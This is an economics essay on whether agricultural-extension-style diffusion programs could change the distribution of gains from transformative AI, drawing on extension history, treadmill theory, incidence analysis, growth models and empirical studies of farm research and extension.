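# Can public diffusion programs shift the distribution of gains from transformative AI?

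## Diffusion programs and the places the gains can go

A diffusion program is a publicly funded effort to help people or firms adopt an existing technology through advice, training, demonstration or access. The best-known kind is agricultural extension, in which publicly paid agents visit farms to share research findings. Most countries run some version of it, usually thinly staffed. In *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, the World Bank puts the normal ratio at one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. If AI becomes powerful enough to remake the economy, it is an open question whether programs of this kind could change who gains from it, and in particular whether they could stop the companies that build the strongest models from keeping most of the gains.

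Some people want to adapt the farm extension model to AI. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier called for a national "AI Extension" in *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?* (2025). In January 2026, the nonprofit SeedAI gathered about 100 experts in Washington who, according to SeedAI's *AI-Ready America*, saw the existing extension service as a ready network for spreading AI. These people mostly worry that small businesses will fall behind large ones. Some economists worry instead about how much of the gains will go to the technology's owners. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centers, to capture most of the extra growth unless governments redistribute it. A diffusion program could fully close the gap between small and large businesses without reducing the share that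 goes to those owners.

### What a diffusion program does

To introduce farmers to a new insect-resistant cotton seed, an extension agent plants a strip of it on a farm that the neighbors drive past, invites them to look at the harvest, and works out with each of them what the seed would cost and save on their land. This work is distinct from research funding, which pays a geneticist to develop the seed; subsidies, which cover part of its price; regulation, which determines where farmers may plant it; and redistribution, which taxes the seed company's profits and sends the money to households.

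The *Smith-Lever Act* (1914), which still governs American extension in amended form, defines extension work in much the same way, as developing practical applications of research and "giving of instruction and practical demonstrations of existing or improved practices or technologies" to people who do not attend the agricultural colleges. Congress also barred the colleges from spending the act's funds on buildings, land or ordinary college teaching.

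An extension agent can change what users know and do, but not who sets the seed's price, holds its patent or owns shares in the company that sells it. The agent can still affect the seller's income in one indirect way, by telling a farmer that a cheaper product would work just as well. Agents can do this because they sell nothing, and SeedAI's participants thought this neutrality was a large part of why farmers trust them. Frazier hopes for something similar in AI, with small firms that understand the tools depending less on large technology companies.

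Some diffusion programs are also subsidies. "Access" can mean free time on a public computer, which is a subsidy in kind. But most of what people call diffusion policy is some form of teaching.

### The American farm model

Congress built the American system in three layers over half a century, and extension came last. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states public land to support colleges of agriculture and the mechanic arts, the "land-grant" colleges. A second Morrill Act in 1890 led to historically Black land-grant colleges, and Congress added tribal colleges in 1994. The Hatch Act of 1887 funded agricultural experiment stations, which are research centers at or attached to each state's land-grant college. By 1900 there were colleges for those who could enroll and stations that produced findings, but no one had the regular job of bringing those findings to working farms. The Smith-Lever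 Act of 1914 created that job by establishing extension.

*The Agricultural Cooperative Extension System* (Bickell 2024) describes three tiers. The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) distributes the federal money and sets broad direction. The land-grant colleges employ the staff and supply the research and teaching. County and regional offices serve the public through farm visits, phone calls, demonstrations, workshops and leaflets. States must generally match the federal money dollar for dollar. Of the federal money above a fixed historical base, the law gives 4 percent to the USDA and divides the rest among the states: a fifth equally, two fifths by rural population and two fifths by farm population. The money therefore follows the number of people on farms, whereas a formula based on output would have sent more to the states with the biggest farms. The formula does not affect which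 farmers within a state get the agent's time.

Cooperative extension is modest in size. Congress appropriated $561.7 million for it in fiscal 2024, about $300 for each American farm and, after inflation, slightly less than in 2017. In *Cooperative Extension System*, Wang (2014) estimates that states and localities provide around 80 percent of total funding. Wang also counts 7,974 full-time-equivalent county agents in 2010, down from 11,441 in 1980. Many of them do not advise farmers on farming. In 2010, sustainable agriculture took about a quarter of staff time, family and consumer education another quarter, and youth work such as 4-H clubs 17 percent.

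Congress noticed fairly early that the service did not reach everyone equally. It later added a section to the Smith-Lever Act for areas with many farms that are too small or too unproductive to be profitable. In it, Congress found that many families on such farms "are not able to make full use" of programs designed for viable farms, and authorized extra money for intensive visits, up to a tenth of the ordinary appropriation. The listed remedies include advice on improving the farm, but also information about jobs elsewhere and help in attracting industry to the area, so Congress did not assume that extension would keep every small farmer in farming.

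Other programs have borrowed the design, among them the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal network that advises small factories.

### Concentration, and of which industry

Concentration is the share of an industry's output, sales or land that its largest producers hold. The USDA Economic Research Service describes two usual measures. The four-firm ratio adds up the market shares of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index squares every firm's percentage share and adds the squares:

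HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Unlike the ratio, the index reflects how market share is divided among the top four firms. If four firms each hold a quarter of the market, the four-firm ratio is 100 percent and the index is 2,500. If one holds 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the ratio is still 100 percent, but the index is 9,412.

Claims about consolidation need to specify the industry, because a single technology usually involves at least two. American farming has consolidated heavily. *Number of U.S. farms continues slow decline* (Keller and Kassel, 2025) reports that the number of farms fell from a peak of 6.81 million in 1935 to 1.88 million in 2024. In 2024, small family farms, which the USDA defines as those with gross cash income under $350,000, were 86 percent of all farms and produced 17 percent of output by value (All Ag News, *Small Farms Dominate In Number, Not Production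 Value*). Large-scale family farms, with $1 million or more, were 5 percent of farms and produced half of output. That is still about 94,000 large farms, and none of them can change the price of corn on its own.

In *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness*, MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie (2023) examined the companies that sell to farms and buy from them. They found that two seed companies accounted for 72 percent of corn acres and 66 percent of soybean acres in 2018–20, and that the four largest meatpackers slaughtered 85 percent of steers and heifers in 2019. They also warn against inferring market power directly from such figures, since an industry can concentrate because its best firms innovate or because large plants are cheaper to run. Still, people worry about concentration among seed companies because it affects who sets the price, whereas their worry about concentration among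 farms is mostly about who gets to make a living from farming.

### Three places a gain can go

When a new technology makes production cheaper or better, the gain can go to the producers who use it, large or small, to their customers through lower prices or better goods, or to the technology's suppliers through what they charge for it. Economists call the final division, after prices and wages have adjusted, the incidence of the gain.

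Genetically engineered cotton shows all three. In the 1990s Monsanto began licensing a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars, so farmers spray less. *The Distribution of Benefits from the Introduction of Transgenic Cotton Varieties* (Traxler and Falck-Zepeda, 1999) estimated who gained in the first two years by comparing its pest-control costs and yields with those of ordinary cotton.

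| Who gained or lost | 1996, rounded $ million (share of total) | 1997, rounded $ million (share of total) |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. cotton farmers | 141 (59%) | 80 (42%) |
| Monsanto | 50 (21%) | 67 (35%) |
| Seed companies | 13 (5%) | 18 (9%) |
| U.S. consumers | 22 (9%) | 14 (7%) |
| Consumers abroad | 37 | 23 |
| Cotton farmers abroad | −22 | −12 |
| World total | 240 | 190 |

Monsanto had a legal monopoly on the gene but could not capture all the gains, because farmers switch only if the new seed is more profitable than the old one. It also charged nearly the same price everywhere, so farmers with the worst caterpillar problems gained the most. Farmers abroad lost because the price of cotton fell for everyone, including growers who had no access to the seed. Falling prices like these drive what the economist Willard Cochrane called the treadmill, in which early adopters profit and late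 ones must adopt or leave farming.

The suppliers' share can be much larger or much smaller than in this case. *Valuing product innovation* (Ciliberto, Moschini and Perry, 2019) estimates that engineered corn and soybeans produced a total gain of $5.18 billion a year in 2007–11, of which seed manufacturers took 56 percent. William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2 percent of the gains from innovation over the postwar period, according to the NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but most innovators lose their advantage when rivals copy them, and a patented seed is unusually hard to copy legally.

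Before 1970, public institutions did most crop breeding and gave their varieties away, and farmers often replanted part of their own harvest (Fuglie and MacDonald 2023, *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power*). Congress created a form of legal protection for new varieties in 1970, and the Supreme Court opened the way to patents on biotechnology in 1980 and confirmed them for plant varieties in 2001. Private research spending rose, and so did yields. Between 1990 and 2020, seed prices rose 463 percent for crops grown mainly from genetically engineered seed, while crop prices rose 56 percent. The extension service was shrinking during this period, but it is hard to see how more county agents would have kept seed prices down when patent law and mergers were pushing them up.

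Suppose a tool saves farms $100 an acre each year, and its maker charges $40 an acre for it. A district has 100,000 acres, half in large farms, which adopt the tool at once, and half in small farms, which do not. The large farms gain $3 million a year and the maker collects $2 million. An extension agent then persuades every small farm to adopt. The small farms now also gain $3 million a year, the same per acre as the large ones. The maker's income doubles to $4 million, while its share of the total gain stays at 40 percent. If competition among farmers later lowers the price of the crop by the equivalent of $60 an acre, the farms lose their gains, their customers gain $6 million a year, and the maker still collects $4 million.

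If a public experiment station had given the tool away, the maker's share of the gains would be zero. Agricultural extension developed under conditions closer to this, with agents who mostly spread things that nobody owned. AI is a mixed case. Companies own the strongest models and charge for their use, but anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's involvement.

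### Transformative AI

Writers on productivity use "frontier firm" to mean a leading adopter, one of the firms that use a technology most productively in their industry, such as a supermarket chain that manages its stock unusually well with AI. Writers on AI use it to mean a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that builds the most capable models. Studies that find small firms catching up with "the frontier" have nearly always compared them with leading adopters, so the findings don't show what frontier developers earn.

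Definitions of "transformative AI" vary in strictness. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". His definition doesn't specify how the economy would work afterwards. Growiec and colleagues use the term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can, and so could fully automate human labor. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, asked the economists at a 2025 conference to assume that something like "a country of geniuses in a data center" exists and to work out the consequences.

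The definition of transformative AI matters a lot for diffusion programs. After a change like the industrial revolution, there are still farmers and shopkeepers, and people can still profit from learning to use the new machines. Under the stricter definition, it is less clear what a diffusion program would teach. A shopkeeper might still gain from an AI that runs the shop, but the gain would come from owning the shop rather than from skill in using the AI. A program to give more people such property would be redistribution rather than diffusion.

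People disagree about how diffusion programs affect who gains from a technology. Frazier, like most advocates of extension, expects programs to narrow the gap between small and large producers, because extension agents give small producers the know-how that large ones can pay for themselves. Others expect programs to speed consolidation, since larger and better-financed producers adopt new methods sooner. The National Research Council's *Publicly Funded Agricultural Research and the Changing Structure of U.S. Agriculture* (2002) found this even for scale-neutral technologies, which small farms can adopt as easily and profitably per unit of output as large ones. The programs may also be too small to matter, and the council's committee doubted that any change in public research policy could by itself offset the market forces behind consolidation. Growiec and colleagues expect that, with transformative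 AI, nearly all income will eventually go to whoever owns the computers and robots, whatever diffusion programs do.

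## What economic theory predicts when a technology is spread

Economic theory gives two seemingly opposite predictions about what happens to an industry when a better method spreads through it. Farm economists usually predict that the price of the crop falls once everyone has the method, and the farms with the thinnest margins leave the industry. Growth economists, who study the whole economy, more often attribute concentration to methods that fail to spread, which lets leading firms pull away from the rest. The two accounts assume different kinds of market, so they conflict less than they seem to.

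### The treadmill

In the treadmill theory, which Cochrane published in 1958, thousands of farms grow the same corn, and none grows enough to move the price. A farmer who finds a cheaper way to grow it therefore keeps the whole saving, which gives each farmer a reason to adopt the new method. CAPI's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) lists this incentive as the first of the two factors in Cochrane's model.

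The early gains from a new technology disappear because everyone has the same incentive to adopt it. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation* describes how this happens in farming. Early adopters sell at the old price and make a windfall. Their neighbors copy them, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer suitable farms remain. Each new adopter adds output, and the price starts to fall. Farmers still using the old method now earn less for the same work, so they adopt too, mostly to stop their losses, but by then the windfall is gone. Those who are too poor or ill to adopt, or whose farms are too small, eventually give up, and the remaining farmers, usually the ones who made the windfalls, take over their land. The process repeats with the next new method.

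Falling prices push late farmers to adopt whether or not an extension agent visits them, so an extension service mainly changes how fast this sequence runs and which farmers adopt early. Who adopts early can matter a great deal. Hutchins and De Marinis (2025), in *King and Cochrane*, apply the treadmill to Black farmers, whose share of American farm operators fell from 14 percent in 1920 to 4 percent in 1969. They connect the decline to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance, all of which affect whether a farmer can adopt in time.

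How far the price falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price changes by 1 percent. Demand for most food is inelastic (its elasticity is below 1) because households do not eat much more bread when it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is 0.5, buyers will take 10 percent more grain only if the price falls by about 20 percent. Farmers' revenue then drops by 12 percent, since 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. If the elasticity were 2, the price would fall by only about 5 percent and revenue would rise.

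Rodgers (1985), in *On the Nonneutrality of Neutral Technological Change in Agriculture*, showed how much turns on this number. In his model, families differ in their talent for farming, and the marginal farmer just breaks even after paying for land, supplies and the wage he could have earned in town. Rodgers then gives every farm the same percentage increase in output, immediately and for free, which is about as fair to small farms as a technology can be. Whether the marginal farmer survives depends on the sign of

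P + Q × P′(Q)

where P is the price, Q is the industry's output and P′(Q) is the change in price when output rises by one unit. The expression gives the change in the industry's total revenue from selling one more unit. It is negative when demand is inelastic, so the marginal farmer starts to lose money and leaves, and the average farm gets bigger. When demand is elastic, the marginal farmer makes a profit, new farmers enter, and the average farm gets smaller. If the elasticity is exactly 1, nothing changes for him.

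A technology designed for small farms can therefore drive them out of business, and one that favors large farms can help marginal ones if demand is elastic enough. Rodgers also noted that a method that helps marginal farmers under a guaranteed price may hurt them in an open market. Exports make demand more elastic, so the same method can ruin farmers who sell only at home without harming those who sell abroad.

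The treadmill theory has weaknesses as an explanation of why farms have disappeared. Agricultural economists have not settled whether long-run demand for American farm products is inelastic, though most of the evidence suggests that it is. Farmers also leave when wages in town rise, with or without new technology, so a falling number of farms does not confirm the theory. The best farmers may not end up with the land, either. In Kislev and Shchori-Bachrach's formal version, skilled farmers adopt a new technology first but may switch to something more profitable once less skilled farmers adopt it and the price drops.

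### Scale neutrality, and why seed can favor large farms

Scale neutrality requires a technology to be as profitable per unit on a small farm as on a large one. The National Research Council noted that people often confuse it with divisibility, which means only that a farm can buy the technology in small amounts. Seed is divisible, as is rbST, a hormone that raises cows' milk yield and that a dairy can buy by the dose, but a tomato harvester is not. A small farm that can buy one bag of seed may still be unable to profit from it.

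The simplest reason a new method can favor large farms is that someone has to learn how to use it, and learning takes about as long for five acres as for five hundred. If learning costs F and the method saves s on each unit, a farm gains only if it sells more than F ÷ s units. Feder, Just and Zilberman (1984), in *Adoption of Agricultural Innovations in Developing Countries*, survey several models with such a minimum size, which rises with the cost of getting information. They also describe a model by Lindner in which large farms hear about new methods sooner because they search harder for them, since the same saving per acre is worth more to them in total.

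Complementary equipment also has a minimum profitable scale. The high-yielding wheat and rice varieties of the Green Revolution often needed fertilizer and irrigation to be worth planting. In a model by Feder, every farm adopts the new seed, but only farms above a certain size sink a well, because a well costs the same whatever area it waters. When cash is short, spending on one leaves less for the other, so a program that promotes one can slow adoption of the other.

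Lack of credit can be an obstacle even when a technology doesn't require a large investment such as a well. Farms can buy fertilizer in small amounts, yet in an Indian study covering 1970–71, 48 percent of small farms gave lack of credit as a major reason for not using it, compared with only 6 percent of large farms.

These barriers can fall. Small farms in Thailand were slow to use tractors but eventually used them as much as large farms did, because they could hire them. Feder and colleagues also cite the economist Vernon Ruttan, who generalized that small farms lagged in adopting Green Revolution seed but typically caught up within a few years, and several Indian studies in which small farms planted it on a larger share of their land than large farms did. This is good evidence that small size need not be a permanent handicap. But catching up after a few years helps small farms less if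 the treadmill is running, because adopters make their windfalls in those first few years.

The handicap also varies with the technology. The National Research Council expected new varieties to change farm structure less when they closely resemble the old ones. It pointed to engineered corn and soybeans, which farmers adopted quickly because they fit into existing routines. Extension agents have little to teach about such crops, so free teaching should help small farms most when a technology takes a lot of learning.

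### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity consists of the skills, data, capital and management a firm needs to profit from a new technology. Unlike the one-time effort of learning a single farming method, it takes years to build, and the firm uses it again for the next technology.

Agricultural economists studied part of this as a question about education. Theodore Schultz argued that in traditional farming, where methods hardly change, farmers already use their resources efficiently, but that the ability to judge new options becomes valuable once methods start changing. The evidence that Feder and colleagues collected mostly fits. In India, for instance, farm managers' schooling earned a higher return in "progressive" districts than in "backward" ones. Huffman found that better-educated American corn farmers adjusted their nitrogen use faster when its price fell, and that extension work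 could partly substitute for education.

Brookings (2026) describes a similar idea for AI, a "bottlenecked diffusion" account in which the gains go to organizations that already have digital skills, good data, capable managers and reliable access to cloud computing. If that account is right, giving every small business a free subscription would do little, because price isn't what holds them back. Brookings also describes a competing account in which generative AI helps less experienced workers most. AI might then supply some of the skill a firm lacks, which a tractor or seed could not. Both accounts could be true if AI helps less experienced workers in well-run firms.

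Differences in firms' absorptive capacity create a tradeoff for diffusion programs. Advisers get the largest gain per visit from well-prepared firms, but focusing on those firms will widen the gap between them and the rest. Helping the least prepared firms can be slower and more expensive, because advisers may have to help with bookkeeping and staffing before the new technology is worth discussing.

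### A worked example

In this invented example, sixty small farms each sell 10 units of a crop in a season and ten large farms each sell 40, so the industry sells 1,000 units. The price is $10 a unit and the cost is $9, which leaves a small farm with a profit of $10 and a large one with $40. A new method cuts the cost to $7 a unit, but learning it costs each farm $15, whatever its size.

A small farm that adopts early still sells at $10. It makes $3 on each of its 10 units and pays $15 to adopt, which leaves a profit of $15, 50% more than before. A large farm that adopts early makes $120 and has $105 left after paying the same $15.

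Suppose that every farm then adopts the method, the price settles at $8, and each farm sells 10 percent more. A small farm now makes $1 on each of 11 units, pays $15 to learn the method, and loses $4. A large farm makes $44, pays $15 and keeps $29. The small farm was still right to adopt, because with the old method it would have lost $1 on each of 10 units, or $10 in total. Every farmer made a sensible choice, but all of them earn less than when they started. At this price, a farm must sell more than 15 units to make a profit, and the small farms sell only 11.

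The $15 is a one-time cost, so a small farm that gets through the first season earns $11 in the next. But its total earnings would take 15 seasons to catch up with what it would have earned using the old method at the old price. On a treadmill, it will probably have to pay to learn another new method long before then.

Now suppose the government teaches the method for free. Small farms earn $11 and large ones $44, each 10 percent more than at the start. The free lessons help the small farms because their losses came from a fixed cost that the government could cover. If the agents had taught only the ten large farms, the small ones would still be losing $4 each, and the program would have widened the gap.

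Finally, suppose one company owns the method and charges $1 for each unit grown with it. The farms' cost rises to $8 a unit, the same as the price, and their profits disappear. The company collects $1 on each of 1,100 units, which is the entire $1,100 the farms were earning. The farms cannot profitably refuse to pay, because the old method still costs $9 a unit.

| Stage | Small farm's profit | Large farm's profit | Supplier's income | Price to buyers |
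|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | $10 | $40 | $0 | $10 |
| One small farm adopts early | $15 for the adopter | $40 | $0 | $10 |
| All adopt and pay to learn | −$4 | $29 | $0 | $8 |
| All adopt, with free teaching | $11 | $44 | $0 | $8 |
| Free teaching and a $1 fee | $0 | $0 | $1,100 | $8 |

Once all farms adopt the method, buyers pay $2 less per unit, no matter who pays for the teaching or whether the company that owns the method charges a fee. But the fee depends on the teaching being free. Small farms that pay for their own lessons are already losing money, so they could not pay the company another $1 per unit for long. With free lessons, the farms would make a profit, but the company takes it through the fee. Taxpayers could end up paying for lessons whose value goes to the company.

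### Buyers, landowners and suppliers

Without the supplier's fee, free teaching leaves the farms in the example $100 a season better off in total than they were under the old method, and the buyers about $2,100 better off. Real splits are usually less lopsided. Alston, Pardey and colleagues, in *The Economics of Agricultural R&D*, give a rule of thumb for the case in which a technology lowers the cost of every unit by the same amount:

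producers' share ≈ η ÷ (η + ε)

Producers' share of the gains is η/(η + ε), and consumers get the rest. Here η is the elasticity of demand, ignoring its minus sign, and ε is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent. If both elasticities are 1, each side gets half. If demand is half as elastic as supply, producers get a third.

The answer changes a lot if the technology does not lower all costs equally. Alston and colleagues calculated producers' share of the total gain under three assumptions. These are their results for a supply elasticity of 1:

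| Where the savings fall | Demand elasticity 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dollar saving on every unit | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Same percentage saving on every unit | 0% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Nothing on the cheapest units, most on the costliest | −100% | −50% | 0% | 40% |

A share of −100 percent means producers lose as much as the technology is worth, and consumers gain twice that. Alston and colleagues say hard evidence on which assumption is right has been elusive.

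The bottom row is a warning for programs that help struggling farms. If advisers mainly help farms with high costs, those farms produce more and the price falls. Efficient farms then sell at the lower price with no saving to offset it, so producers as a group could lose even if the program achieves its aim. The calculation is stylized, and only a large program would move a national price, but programs that reach only a few farms do not change the structure of an industry either.

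The producers' share of the gains may not stay with the people who farm. Levins argues that it goes to landowners. In his hypothetical example, an acre of corn brings in $300 and costs $200 to grow, leaving $100 for the farmer and the landlord. Farmers bid against each other for the land until one agrees to pay $80 in rent and live on $20. Higher crop prices would only raise the rent. Levins notes that farmers rented over 40 percent of American farmland, and that non-farm landlords' income grew tenfold between 1951 and 1997 while net farm income less than tripled. His remedy is for farmers to bargain collectively. His example probably overstates the problem, since farmers who are better than their rivals can outbid them and still keep something, as they do in Rodgers's model. But gains do tend to go to the owners of whatever is in fixed supply, such as land.

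In AI, the gains may go to the supplier. Alston and colleagues point out that the standard farm model assumes freely available public research and does not fit technology that a company owns. As with Monsanto's cotton, the next best option limits what the owner can charge. If the farms in the example knew about a free alternative that lowered the cost to $7.25 a unit, the company could charge only 25 cents. It would collect $275, leaving the farms with $825.

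### Models in which slow diffusion concentrates an industry

In *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory*, Akcigit and Ates (2021) use growth models to try to explain several trends in the American economy since around 1980. Sales have concentrated in fewer firms, markups over cost have risen, entrepreneurs start fewer new firms, and the productivity gap between leading firms and the rest has widened. They conclude that a decline in the spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest could be a significant cause.

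In their kind of model, two firms compete in each industry. When they are level, competition keeps profits thin. When one gets ahead, it can charge more, and it keeps its lead until the other either invents its way back or learns what the leader knows. A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows why the speed of learning matters. Suppose that each year a leader emerges in 10 percent of the level industries, and that the laggard catches up in 30 percent of the industries that have a leader. Over time, the share of industries with a leader settles at

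10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25 percent

If catching up slows to 10 percent a year, the share rises to 50 percent, although nobody has become any better at inventing.

Akcigit and Ates call this change in the mix of industries a composition effect. They distinguish it from an incentive effect, which is how firms respond to the competition they face. The incentive effect can work against diffusion. If rivals can copy a new method immediately, the inventor would earn little from it and may not develop it. Public research funding can reduce this trade-off, because a public laboratory does not need to profit from what it finds.

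*Mind the Knowledge Gap!* (Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco, 2023) simulates an economy of interacting firms and reproduces most of the trends that Akcigit and Ates describe. This shows that a knowledge gap could have caused the trends, but other causes could produce the same ones. A report by EIG uses patent data to make a similar argument. ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) objects that the report's model assumes market power and a widening productivity gap are the root causes, so the model cannot be evidence that they are. This is a fair criticism of using a model as proof, but it does not show that the mechanism is wrong.

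The treadmill and the growth models differ mainly in the markets they describe. Cochrane's farmers are numerous, sell identical goods, and get their technology from outside, often from a public laboratory. In the growth models, a few firms set their own prices, and the knowledge that could spread belongs to the leader. Restaurants that adopt AI for bookkeeping look more like Cochrane's farmers, while frontier developers look more like the leaders in the growth models. For those developers, diffusion means rivals learning how to build comparable AI through published research, staff who change jobs, or open-weight models. Teaching restaurants to use AI does not speed that up, so an extension service for AI users would not necessarily reduce concentration among AI developers, even if Akcigit and Ates are right.

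All these models also assume that farmers and workers still have something to sell, which models of AI that replaces labor do not.

### What to look for in the evidence

| Theory | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Treadmill | Prices fall as adoption spreads, early adopters' extra profits fade, and producers leave fastest where demand is inelastic |
| Fixed costs of adoption | Large users adopt first, by a wider margin where there is more to learn or buy, and the gap narrows when teaching, credit or hired equipment is available |
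| Absorptive capacity | Access alone changes little, and the same help produces larger gains in better-prepared firms |
| Ownership by a supplier | The supplier's income rises with adoption, and its fees are lower where close substitutes exist |
| Growth models | Where laggards learn faster, productivity gaps shrink, more firms enter, and leaders' share of sales falls |

The theories disagree most clearly about the number of producers after a technology has spread widely. Cochrane's theory predicts fewer producers when demand is inelastic, while the growth models predict more competition.

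Comparing producers who got help with producers who did not cannot show whether a diffusion program made small producers better off overall. In the worked example, after the price has fallen, a small farm that received free lessons earns $11, and a small farm that still uses the old method loses $10. A study of the two would put the benefit of the lessons at $21, which is what they are worth to a farm at that point. But the farm with the lessons earned $10 before the new method existed, so it is only $1 better off. The other $20 is the fall in the other farm's earnings. Similarly, a county with a good extension service might keep its small farms while the extra grain it grows lowers the price for small farms everywhere else. Extension would then appear to save small farms in a comparison of counties, even if it was helping to close them in the country as a whole.

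## Statistical studies of farm research and extension

Economists estimate the effects of farm research and extension by comparing places, such as states that spent more with states that spent less, or counties near a research station with counties far from one. Few have done so. In 2002, the National Research Council wrote that "very little empirical evidence exists" on whether public farm research had changed the size and number of farms. It described two studies, both of which linked public spending to larger farms. Later work has found that extension helped keep farmers in business, and studies of experiment stations and laboratories mostly examine where productivity rose. These studies often measure different things, so their results may not conflict even where they appear to.

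All of these studies have to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. The number of American farms fell from 5.4 million in 1950 to 2.7 million in 1969. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Innovation, Growth, and Structural Change in American Agriculture*, attribute the decline partly to better-paid jobs in town and partly to technology that let fewer people work more land. Huffman and Evenson (2001), in *Structural and productivity change in US agriculture, 1950-1982*, report that Kislev and Peterson (1982) could explain most of the growth in farm size between 1930 and 1970 by the rising price of labor relative to machinery. Wages, machinery, research budgets and farm sizes all moved steadily in one direction for decades, which makes it easy to mistake one cause for another.

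### Public research and larger farms

Busch and colleagues (1984), a group of rural sociologists, studied how public research was related to farm structure, about a decade after the activist Jim Hightower accused the land-grant colleges of serving agribusiness. They used state data for 1915–1973 from the agricultural censuses and the USDA. They measured public research by its spending and staff, and farm structure by average farm size, the number of farms above 1,000 acres, and the share of farms that were large. According to the National Research Council, they estimated several equations together and controlled for factors such as farm mortgage debt, government payments and the value of farm output. Public research was associated with larger farms on every measure, most strongly with the share of large farms.

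Research spending and farm size are correlated, but the cause could run the other way, because states with big commercial farms have growers who can lobby for research. Estimating the equations together helps only if some variable affects research spending without directly affecting farm size, and such variables are hard to find. Controlling for the value of farm output is also doubtful. Research presumably raises that value, so holding it constant removes part of the effect that Busch and colleagues wanted to measure.

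Huffman and Evenson had better data, which covered 42 states from 1950 to 1982. They left out New England, Alaska and Hawaii, which produced little. Their six equations cover the productivity of crops and of livestock, how far farms specialize in each, farm size, and the odds that a farmer also works off the farm. They measured size by the services that a farm's land, machinery and breeding animals provide in a year, so a dairy that doubles its herd on the same land counts as a bigger farm.

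Huffman and Evenson then used the model to simulate the period with some causes held at their 1950 levels. In these simulations, growth in public research, extension and farmers' schooling made farms 17 percent larger by 1982. Private research, wages and prices made them 7 percent larger, and farm subsidies made almost no difference. Huffman and Evenson concluded that public research and education mattered at least as much for farm size as private research and markets did, and that farming would have changed in major ways even if public policy had stayed as it was in 1950.

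Very little of the 17 percent comes from research. Multiplying each coefficient in their model by the change in its variable between 1950 and 1982 gives the following breakdown:

| Public activity | Approximate effect on average farm size by 1982 |
|---|---|
| Livestock extension | +16% |
| Farmers' schooling | +3% |
| Crop research | +2% |
| Livestock research | −1% |
| Crop extension | −3% |

The National Research Council cited the paper as evidence that public research and development is associated with larger farms, but these figures are mainly evidence about livestock advisers. A plausible reason is that, as Huffman and Evenson explain, crop farmers have to plant and harvest in short seasons on land they can't move, while livestock farmers can move animals indoors and raise them in batches, much as a factory would. Good advice on feeding, housing and animal health may therefore be worth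 most to farmers who expand.

The 7 percent for private research and markets is less reliable, because it is the small remainder of large effects that nearly cancel. The same arithmetic implies that private crop research alone would have shrunk the average farm by more than 60 percent, that private livestock research would have nearly doubled its size, and that rising wages would have added almost half. Pesticide and machinery companies are unlikely to have made farms that much smaller. The model probably could not separate the effects of the two kinds of private research, since Huffman and Evenson built both measures from national totals that they divided among the states.

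The ranking also depends on when the study ends, and would have been reversed if it had ended in 1974. By then, private research and markets had enlarged farms by about 24 percent, and public research and education had enlarged them much less. The private effect then shrank while the public one grew quickly. Farms grew by about 75 percent over the whole period, so the study attributes most of the growth to a time trend, which stands for unmeasured factors that changed steadily.

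Changes in the model also seem to matter. Evenson and Huffman's earlier working paper, *Long-Run Structural and Productivity Change in U.S. Agriculture*, listed government commodity programs among the causes of change, whereas the 2001 article gives these programs almost no role. The Hatch Act, which funds the experiment stations, also funded some of the work.

### Extension and the farmers who stayed

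Goetz and Davlasheridze (2017), in *State-Level Cooperative Extension Spending and Farmer Exits*, studied whether extension keeps farmers in agriculture or speeds their exit. They used annual data on the 50 states from 1983 to 2010, when nearly 500,000 more farmers left than started. The two estimated that without extension this net loss would have been 137,700 farmers, or 28 percent, larger.

They give more detail in a policy brief from Penn State, where Goetz works. Extension spending was associated with higher net farm income, which they think is how it kept farmers in business. Subsidies were associated with more exits. They suggest that farmers who receive subsidies may use the money to buy out their neighbors. That could be right, but many American farm subsidies pay out more when crop prices are low, and low prices also drive farmers out of business, so subsidies could be associated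 with exits without causing them.

Federal subsidies averaged $6,572 a farm over the period, and federal extension spending averaged $266. Goetz and Davlasheridze calculate that moving $100 per farmer each year from subsidies to research and extension would have kept another 55,000 farmers in farming, or 550 for each extra dollar per farm. The 137,700 farmers kept by the existing $266 work out at about 520 per dollar, so the estimate seems to assume that each dollar has nearly the same effect, all the way down to zero spending. No state spent nothing, and the first few dollars of advice may be worth much more or much less than the last few.

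They also argue that extension is a cheap way to keep jobs. They put its annual cost at about $1,000 a farm, counting state money and research, and compare that with the $100,000 or more that states often pay for each job when they recruit a car plant. But this compares the cost of serving a farm with the cost of creating a job. The $1,000 is spent on every farm, every year, and most farmers would have stayed regardless. With about two million farms, it adds up to some $54 billion over 27 years, or nearly $400,000 for each of the 137,700 farmers. That figure is too harsh on extension, because extension does many other things with the money and many of those farmers stayed for years.

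The economist Jayson Lusk doubted that the study had identified cause and effect. In *Impacts of Agricultural Extension*, he pointed out that a thriving farm sector will lobby for more extension, so healthy farming could cause the spending rather than result from it. Goetz and Davlasheridze partly guard against this by using only federal spending from earlier years, since a state's farmers have less influence over federal spending than over state spending.

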